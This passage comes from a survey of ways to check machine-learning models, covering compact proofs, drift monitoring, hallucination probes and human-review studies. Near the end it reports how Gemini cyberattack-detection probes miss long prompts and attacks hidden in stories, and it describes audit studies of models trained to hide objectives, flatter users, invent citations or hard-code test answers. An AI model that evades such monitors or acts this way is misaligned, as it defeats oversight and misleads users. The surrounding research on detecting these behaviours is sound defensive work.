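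| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full mechanism with further approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof depends on a property of one-layer transformers of this kind. For example, if the model is right on all inputs made up of 40, 5 and a final 22, and on all those made up of 40, 17 and a final 22, it must also be right on the input 5, 17, 40, 22. The proof therefore only has to check the simpler inputs.

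The third proof avoids checking even those one by one. Because attention rises steadily with the size of a number, the proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. It also simplifies some of the model's matrices by keeping only their main pattern and bounding the rest.

All four proofs are about the same models, so the lower figures come from differences in the proofs. A short proof assumes that anything it leaves unexplained does as much damage to accuracy as possible, so the accuracy it can guarantee falls as it ignores more of the model's detail.

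Knowing which parts of a calculation vary can recover some of the loss. Suppose that a model adds two quantities, $y$ and $-y+z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The lowest possible sum is −0.1. A proof that adds the separate minimums, 0 and −10.1, gives a bound of −10.1, but reaching that sum would require $y$ to be 0 and 10 at once. A proof that uses the fact that the second quantity depends mainly on $y$ can cancel the $y$ terms and treat only $z$ as unknown, which gives a bound of exactly −0.1. Without a trick of this kind, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

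### Unexplained errors that add up

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, and each simplification was accurate. But they could not explain how the leftover errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst combination in the proof. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

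If 100 independent errors are each equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, their total will usually be within about 2 of zero, but it could be as large as 10 in either direction. A model that gives the right answer unless the total error exceeds 3 would almost always be right, but a worst-case argument couldn't guarantee this. The gap between typical and worst-case error is likely to grow with more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel out, and suggest settling for arguments about typical errors. Such arguments might work for larger models, but they would not be strict proofs.

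Researchers can also use the bounds to check an explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be closer to the true accuracy when the model matched the simplified mechanism more closely. In the clearest case, this match explained 41% of the variation in the bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple any causal account of a mechanism is. It also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Compact proofs are a stricter test than a few interventions because they must account for every input in the distribution. They have so far been much harder to apply, since the original study used one-layer models on a toy task.

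A random test is usually more practical for someone who only wants to know a model's accuracy. A score of 99.9% on 1,000 random inputs would put the true accuracy at 95.6% or more, with 95% confidence. The second proof guarantees a similar figure and also identifies inputs on which the model is definitely right. Such proofs would be most valuable where failures are too rare for a test to find. But proving that a model fails less than once in a billion cases would require an extremely tight bound, and short proofs have so far given loose ones.

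### Inputs and requirements that a proof does not cover

Both kinds of proof apply only to a stated set of inputs. VeriX considers changes of limited size to certain pixels of one image. It doesn't cover another patient's X-ray, or even the same X-ray moved sideways by one pixel, which could change many pixel values by far more than 5%. A hospital could partly deal with this by drawing 1,000 images at random and counting how many the classifier gets right and provably continues to get right under small changes. If the count is 900, the share of all images from the same source that would pass this test is within 4.3 percentage points of 90%, again with 95% confidence.

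An accuracy bound depends on the distribution in the same way. In the models that find the largest number, the copying mechanism is less dependable for numbers below about 7. This hardly affects accuracy when all numbers are equally likely, because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs consist entirely of numbers below 7. A proven accuracy of 99.98% would still allow the model to be wrong on all of them, so the proof would guarantee nothing if someone used the model only for such small numbers. Gross and colleagues' method can handle other distributions, but someone has to specify the right one.

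A proof can also be correct but address the wrong requirement. VeriX checks whether a prediction stays the same, and it produces an explanation even when the prediction is wrong. The program that answers "no pneumonia" for every image would pass any such check with an empty sufficient reason. For an accuracy bound, the requirement is a rule that gives the right answer for every input in the distribution. Such a rule is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one for detecting pneumonia in X-rays. One could prove how well a classifier matches a fixed collection of labelled images, but running the classifier on all of them would show the same thing.

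Doshi-Velez and Kim argued for interpretability on the grounds that people can't always state a requirement in full. A proof needs a complete requirement, so it can't replace a person who looks at a model's reasons and notices a problem that nobody had thought to rule out. But it can confirm what she finds. If she suspects that a lender's model uses postcodes, a verifier could try to prove that changing the postcode never alters a given decision. If the verifier finds an exception, she has a concrete case to show the lender.

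## Flagging unreliable predictions during use

The tests and proofs that developers run before deploying a system describe its behavior on whole sets of inputs. Someone using the system wants to know whether to act on a particular prediction, and whether this week's predictions are as good as last month's. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, use the term "point-wise reliability" for judging each new output separately and rejecting those that seem unreliable. They suggest checking whether the training data contain similar cases, and whether the model was accurate on them.

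Operators can easily judge a system's recent predictions by counting the mistakes if the correct answers arrive quickly. A parcel depot, for example, learns within days that a parcel went to the wrong address. But a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, so until then it needs a warning sign that does not depend on knowing the outcome.

### Calibration and AUROC

A warning sign is usually a number attached to each prediction, such as the model's stated confidence. Calibration and AUROC measure different properties of this number.

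A calibrated model, as in the comparisons of image classifiers, is right as often as its stated confidence implies:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c$$

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is another name for the AUC that Caruana's team used to compare pneumonia models. For a warning score, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong outputs have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong output has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If every wrong output had a higher score than every right one, the AUROC would be 1.

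A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Halving every warning score would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. AUROC is more useful for deciding which outputs to check first. Calibration matters more for estimating accuracy, since a calibrated model's average confidence over a week estimates its accuracy that week. But a change in conditions can make a calibrated model overconfident, and the estimate is then too high when it would be most useful.

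### Tracing errors to a feature

A rise in a model's average error does not show what went wrong, and a fault that affects few cases may not raise the average noticeably. A team that included Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, addressed both problems in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). SHAP normally divides a prediction among the input features, but the team used it to divide the model's loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. If $\ell$ is the loss on a case $x$ with true answer $y$, then

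$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average loss over a set of reference cases. A negative $\phi_i$ means that using feature $i$ reduced the error on this case, and a positive one means that it increased the error. Plotting $\phi_i$ over time shows whether the feature is still helping.

The team tried this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They had four years of records from two large hospitals, and they trained the model on the first year and treated the other three as if the model were in use. The plots showed three faults:

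- The team had planted one fault on purpose. In the last third of the records, operating room 6 carried the label of room 13 and vice versa. The contribution of room 6 to the loss changed from negative to positive where the swap began.
- General anaesthesia briefly began to increase the error. A broken link in one hospital's record system had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures, and nobody had noticed this when cleaning the data.
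- A feature marking a procedure for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, gradually changed from helpful to harmful. New catheters and changes in staffing had made the procedure quicker.

The overall loss did not reveal the swapped rooms because few procedures took place in them. If they accounted for 2% of procedures and the swap raised the error there by half, the overall error would rise by only 1%. Tracking the inputs would also miss the swap if the hospital used both rooms equally often, since each room number would appear as often as before.

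These results are good evidence that dividing up the loss can expose faults that don't show in an average, especially as two of the three faults were real. They don't show how many false alarms a hospital would get from watching every feature. With 100 features and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each per week, it could expect about one a week. The method also needs the true outcomes. A hospital knows the length of an operation as soon as it ends, but the method would not help the lender, who waits years for repayment.

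### Explanation shift

Without the true outcomes, one can still track how the model arrives at its predictions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define explanation shift as the statistical distance between a model's attributions on familiar data and its attributions on new data. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the original conditions.
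2. Compute them for the new cases, using the same model.
3. Train a second, simple classifier to tell the two sets of SHAP values apart.
4. Measure its AUROC on cases it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means it found no difference.
5. If the AUROC is clearly higher, look at the classifier's weights to see which features changed.

They compare this with tracking inputs or predictions, using artificial examples in which they know exactly what changed:

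| Change | Each input separately | Predictions | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features become correlated | No difference | Different | Different |
| A feature the model does not use shifts | Different | No difference | No difference |
| Two features swap ranges, and the effects cancel | Different | No difference | Different |

In the first example, the model predicts the product of two features that each average zero, and SHAP attributes half the product to each feature. When the correlation between the features rises from 0 to 0.2, the product is positive about 56% of the time instead of 50%, although each feature's own distribution stays the same.

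The table is stronger evidence against tracking each input separately than against tracking predictions, which worked as well as tracking SHAP values on the first two changes. The two methods differed only on the third change, where an alarm may not be useful. The right answer there is the sum of the two features, so a model that had learned the sum would still be right. A clearer advantage of SHAP values is that they can show which features are responsible for a change. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict who had a long commute. Its SHAP values in 2018 had changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

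More seriously, explanation shift cannot detect concept shift, in which the same inputs begin to have different right answers. The SHAP values of a prediction depend only on the model and the inputs, so they stay the same. With the quicker heart procedure, for example, the hospital could record the same inputs as before, and only a comparison with the true durations would reveal the problem. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy. A later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), reports that explanation shift detects changes in the inputs better than the best methods it was compared with, but repeats both limits.

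Companies can already buy tools of this kind. According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI both monitor attributions and use changes in them as a possible sign of worse performance. It is unclear, according to the paper, when these changes reliably indicate a real decline.

The opposite error occurs when attributions stay stable while performance falls. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that this can happen when noise is added to the inputs of models built from decision trees. In some cases, false positives rose sharply for protected groups but the attributions did not change. Their measure of stability is fairly coarse because it compares only which features rank highest and in what order. A model can make many more mistakes without any change in that ranking, and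 a comparison of all the SHAP values might have been more sensitive.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several signals, including a test for changes in the inputs and an estimate of accuracy from the model's confidence, and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. This should miss fewer problems but raise more false alarms. If four independent signals each give a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks, at least one of them will do so in almost 19% of normal weeks.

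Attributions are probably more useful for finding the cause of a problem than for detecting it. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, claims that changes in SHAP values identify causes and guide repairs better than error tracking alone.

### How far a model can change before a prediction does

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, score each prediction by how wrong the model could be without that prediction changing. A user can consult this robustness score when deciding about a single case. An uncertainty score instead estimates how much doubt there is about the prediction.

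They use classifiers that assign a probability $P(c,x)$ to every combination of a class $c$ and a set of features $x$, and that predict the most probable class for the features they are given. To alter such a model, one replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of its distribution with any other distribution $Q$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$$

The score is the value of $\varepsilon$ at which some choice of $Q$ first changes the prediction. The most damaging $Q$ puts all its probability on the same features combined with the runner-up class. If the model gives the predicted class and the runner-up probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ in combination with these features, the prediction changes when $(1-\varepsilon)p_1=(1-\varepsilon)p_2+\varepsilon$, which gives

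$$\varepsilon=\frac{p_1-p_2}{1+p_1-p_2}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses for two patients:

| Patient | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Confidence | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common set of symptoms | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.074 |
| Rare set of symptoms | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 90% | 0.0008 |

The model is equally confident about both patients, but altering less than 0.1% of its distribution could change the second prediction, compared with about 7% for the first. Confidence depends on the ratio of $p_1$ to $p_2$, whereas the robustness score depends on the difference between them, which is always small for unusual cases. The score can therefore show that a confident prediction is based on very little data.

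To test the scores, Detavernier and De Bock ranked predictions from least to most reliable, rejected them in that order, and measured the accuracy of those that remained. They also tried a second robustness score, which alters the separate parts of the model, and a combined ranking:

$$h_i=\gamma\,n_{u,i}+(1-\gamma)\,n_{\varepsilon,i}$$

Here $n_{u,i}$ and $n_{\varepsilon,i}$ are the ranks of prediction $i$ by uncertainty and by robustness, and the training data determine the weight $\gamma$.

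When 10% of predictions were rejected on a breast cancer data set, the combined ranking left fewer than half as many mistakes among the remaining predictions as uncertainty alone did. But averaged over all rejection rates, accuracy rose only from 99.68% to 99.78%. Some other data sets showed larger average gains. Across 14 data sets, with a common measure of uncertainty, the combined ranking beat both uncertainty alone and robustness alone on eight when it used the first robustness score, and on four when it used the second. On the rest, it was often a close second. Detavernier and De Bock conclude that the combined ranking outperforms both, which seems too strong for the second score.

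The experiments used only naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type that treats features as independent within each class, and excluded all continuous features. Combining robustness and uncertainty scores is also untested under distribution shift, although earlier work by the same researchers found that robustness scores did better than uncertainty scores under shift in artificial data. A high score doesn't make a prediction right, since a model can be firmly wrong about a common kind of case.

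### Probes for invented statements

Language models need different warning signs, because one long answer can contain dozens of true statements and a few invented ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, as the model writes.

They collected long answers to prompts that asked for many specific facts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities and labelled each one as supported or not. For each word fragment $i$ in an answer, the probe calculates a probability from the activations $h_i$ at a late layer:

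$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The highest probability within an entity is its warning score. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the language model's own weights. This can change what the model writes, but an extra penalty in training kept the change very small while the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three signals that need no labelled data. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's chosen word fragment was, and entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next fragments. Semantic entropy requires repeated sampling. It groups several answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model:

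| Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Long medical answers | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |

The probes had a large advantage on long answers, including medical ones, which were not in the training data. On trivia, plain entropy did better than the linear probe, so a developer whose system gives only short answers might not need to label any data. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, both probes beat all three signals on every test. Repeated sampling also fails to flag a false answer that the model gives every time, because the semantic entropy is low, and taking more samples cannot fix this.

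The result on mathematics is surprising because the problems contain no invented names or dates and the probes were not trained on them. It suggests that the probes detect a more general signal of whether an answer is right, perhaps related to the circuit for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on their own model's text. Obeso and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the signal is mostly independent of the model. Another possibility is that the model being probed detects false statements in the text using facts it learned in training, which would fit their finding that probes on larger models did better.

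The labels limit what these figures can show. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling method found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The method also counted an entity as invented if its search did not find enough information, so the probes may partly have learned to flag true but obscure facts. An answer can also be false without containing an invented entity, for instance if it credits a real person with somebody else's discovery.

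### Why most alarms can be false

AUROC doesn't depend on how common mistakes are, but the share of alarms that are right does. Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are wrong, and a probe flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong and the probe flags 180 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 right ones. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

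$$\frac{180}{180+980}\approx 0.16$$

The same probe gives very different results when mistakes are rarer or more common:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |

A probe whose alarms are usually false can still be useful. Reviewers who check all 1,160 flagged outputs will see 180 of the 200 mistakes, compared with about 23 on average in a random sample of the same size. If they correct every mistake they see, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. But blocking every flagged output automatically would be a bad idea, because it would remove 980 good outputs to stop 180 bad ones. For half of the alarms to be right, the probe would have to flag fewer than 2% of the good outputs.

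Obeso and colleagues' best probes flagged about 70% of invented entities in long answers, with a false alarm rate of 10%. If 2% of entities were invented, only one alarm in eight would be correct. A long answer with 30 true entities would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm, if each entity independently had a 10% chance of triggering one.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the larger Llama model whenever its probe score went above a threshold, so that it declined to answer. On a set of difficult factual questions, the model normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing the number of false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for practical use.

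### When the inputs change

A probe is a trained model, so distribution shift can make it fail too. In the study of invented entities, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones, so the long answers were more useful as training data, though also more expensive.

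The drop can be much larger. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is a different task from detecting false statements. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million word fragments, in which a harmful request might be next to a large amount of ordinary code:

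| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Attention probe, highest average over 10 fragments | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1% |
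| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the first two failures. If 100 harmful fragments score +4 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score avoids this, but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless fragment in a million had a high score, a prompt with 900,000 harmless fragments would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. Taking the highest average over a short window is a compromise that reduces the influence of a single odd fragment. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

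Changing the design did not help with every kind of shift. When a language model hid each attack inside a story, the probe with 10-fragment windows missed 42% of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A test on familiar prompts would not have revealed this weakness, so developers should test a probe, like the main model, on the kinds of input it will receive in use.

Alarms are also less reliable when attacks are rare. The same probe gave false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so if one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried using the probe as a first filter, accepting its result when the score was very high or very low and sending the remaining cases to a language model. The probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed, so running it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running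 another language model. One combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

The language model in such a combination can't correct mistakes on prompts it never receives. If the averaging probe were the first filter, most long attacks might score low enough to pass without a second check. A developer can look for such misses by also sending the language model a random sample of the prompts the probe has cleared.

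## Whether explanations help people notice errors

Sending a system's doubtful outputs to reviewers helps only if the reviewers recognise the mistakes. With the probe that flags 180 of 200 mistakes, for example, reviewers who recognised only 40% of the flagged mistakes would reduce the error rate from 2% to 1.28%, whereas recognising all of them would reduce it to 0.2%. People often hope that explanations will help reviewers recognise more mistakes.

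Even a faithful explanation may not help people notice errors. Suppose a lender's model approves two applicants because they have the same high income and no missed payments. One of them has just lost her job, which the application form doesn't ask about. The SHAP scores for the two applicants are identical and describe the model correctly, but a loan officer can't tell from them which approval is a mistake. In other cases the explanation contains a clue, such as a highlighted ward label, but the reviewer overlooks it. She might also find the explanation so reassuring that she checks the case less carefully.

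Only an experiment with people can show the net result of these effects. The user studies by Ribeiro's and Adebayo's teams tested whether people would trust or recommend a whole classifier, not whether they would catch its individual mistakes.

### What to measure

Let $a$ be the share of correct outputs that reviewers accept, and $r$ the share of wrong outputs that they reject. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. The benefit of an explanation is the change in $a$ and $r$ compared with a group that sees the same predictions without explanations. Comparing with people who have no AI would mix the benefit of the explanation with that of the prediction.

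Both numbers are necessary, since a reviewer who accepts everything has a perfect $a$ and catches nothing. The sum $a+r-1$ is 0 for anyone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and 1 for a reviewer who never misjudges an output. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, the share of outputs that reviewers judge correctly is

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

This overall figure can hide a serious problem. In an invented example, the model is right 90% of the time:

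| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted ($a$) | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong outputs rejected ($r$) | 40% | 20% |
| All outputs judged correctly | 85% | 90.2% |
| $a+r-1$ | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The explanation improves reviewers' accuracy by about 5 percentage points but halves the number of mistakes they catch. For every 1,000 outputs, they reject 72 fewer correct ones but let 20 more mistakes through. The explanation therefore does more harm than good if a missed mistake is more than 3.6 times as bad as a needless rejection, as it probably would be in much of medicine.

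Many experiments report only overall accuracy. In a more extreme case, the pilot in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice. Such a study can't measure $r$ at all, and an explanation that made people accept everything would look like a success.

### Seeing the workings of a simple model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) probably reports the most thorough experiments on this question. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

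The first experiment ended with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this price than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of an eight-feature model with hidden weights, and they would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the predictions. Participants therefore relied too little on the model when it was good, and seeing the weights did not help. They also relied on it too much when it was badly wrong, and seeing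 the weights made this worse.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they heard about the model, and the harm did not appear. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference between the groups was not significant when there was one.

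In three of the four experiments, transparency made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The researchers also assigned participants at random and registered their hypotheses in advance, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the evidence comes from one type of model and a few unusual apartments, so it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

### Clinicians and biased models

Medical professionals might do better on a task they know. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

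Half of them saw the model's predictions alone, and half also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. Some predictions came from models that the team had biased on purpose. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed from about 73% without AI:

| Model | Prediction alone | With heat map |
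|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased on purpose | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy the clinicians had lost, and this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped a little. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

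The heat maps were not enough because a clinician still had to notice that the bright area was bone, remember that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour told the university that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. This study suggests that a developer could meet that request without giving patients much protection.

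### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts doing their normal job. They reviewed 1,300 real payments to an online retailer, half of them fraudulent and all of them payments the retailer's model was uncertain about. The analysts worked first with the payment data alone, then also with the model's risk score, and finally also with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

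| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | False alarms on legitimate payments | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With the score alone, the analysts were right about as often as if they had approved every payment. Their ability to tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones, measured as the share of fraud caught minus the share of false alarms, fell from 20 points with the data alone to 5. With explanations, it rose to between 13 and 19 points. However, none of the improvements in accuracy over the score alone was statistically significant, and no explanation brought accuracy back to the level of the data alone. Analysts did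 work faster with explanations than with the data alone.

Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the recovery. The figures measure how well the analysts detected fraud, not how well they detected the model's mistakes, and an analyst can catch more fraud just by following the score when it is right. Calculating $a$ and $r$ would require separating the payments for which the score was right from those for which it was not.

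A follow-up with a more realistic design, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), found that fraud analysts were slower with explanations than with the score alone. The analysts still reported high confidence when they had explanations, so asking reviewers whether an explanation helps is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

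### Searching a model for a planted fault

An auditor has more time than someone reviewing one payment a minute, and can examine the model from many angles. In 2025, Anthropic and its partners gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training was scored. Four teams who did not know the objective then searched for it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it.

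This is good evidence that people can find a planted fault without knowing beforehand what it is. But three successes out of four don't show whether the teams succeeded because of interpretability tools, other methods or their own skill. A team also can't repeat the search with different tools once it knows the answer.

To compare tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to avoid admitting it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

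| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

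The first three tools need no access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

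In one case, the model was biased against the regulation of AI. Ordinary conversation revealed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into internal features that people can label, raised the number to 8. Having the model continue plain text, with a helper, raised it to 15.

The agent also had some of the same difficulties as the human reviewers. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed internal features for the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Changing the activations towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Since the agent could make nine wrong guesses without a penalty, the success rates do not measure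 false alarms.

### Trials and meta-analyses

Single experiments vary a lot, so it helps to look at averages. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks (XAI stands for explainable AI). People who had predictions and explanations did clearly better than people with no support. The comparison that isolates the explanation, with 7,706 participants, found a much smaller benefit:

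| Studies comparing explanations with predictions alone | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is about 1 point. Even this may be too high, since the gain in the table was smallest in the best studies.

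*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. The two meta-analyses probably share some experiments, so they are not fully independent. Both measure overall performance, so a rise in $a$ could hide a fall in $r$.

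Results from medical imaging are similar. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

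Explanations have helped in some studies. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* reports that when readers and the AI were both wrong, seeing an explanation of the AI's prediction moved readers towards the right answer. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, explanations of an AI's general logic helped domain experts judge their own ability, and the experts then delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. This is a different kind of benefit, because an expert can learn when to delegate without getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

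*Exploring the impact of explainable AI* calls the evidence inconclusive on whether feature-based explanations improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance. That seems fair for error detection, which few experiments measure directly. But there is now enough evidence on overall accuracy to say that explanations usually improve it little compared with showing the prediction alone.

### Whether the display, the users or the task is to blame

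A supporter of explanations could object that these experiments used poor displays, untrained people or the wrong task, and there is some evidence for each objection.

The warning about unusual apartments is the best evidence about displays, because a short message removed the harm from seeing the weights. But the message described the apartment rather than the model, and it didn't make the weights useful, so the experiment supports warnings about unusual cases more than it supports better explanations. The results with AI agents are more favourable to the reply. Having a model continue plain text was no better than ordinary conversation when the agent wrote the prompts itself, but it was the best tool when a helper model wrote them. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, so switching from feature scores to counterfactuals, for example, is probably not enough.

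Training might help clinicians, who don't normally learn to read a model's heat maps. The fraud analysts, however, were experienced users of the system they were reviewing. What reviewers know about the task may matter more than what they know about the explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI had the same accuracy on two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
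|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
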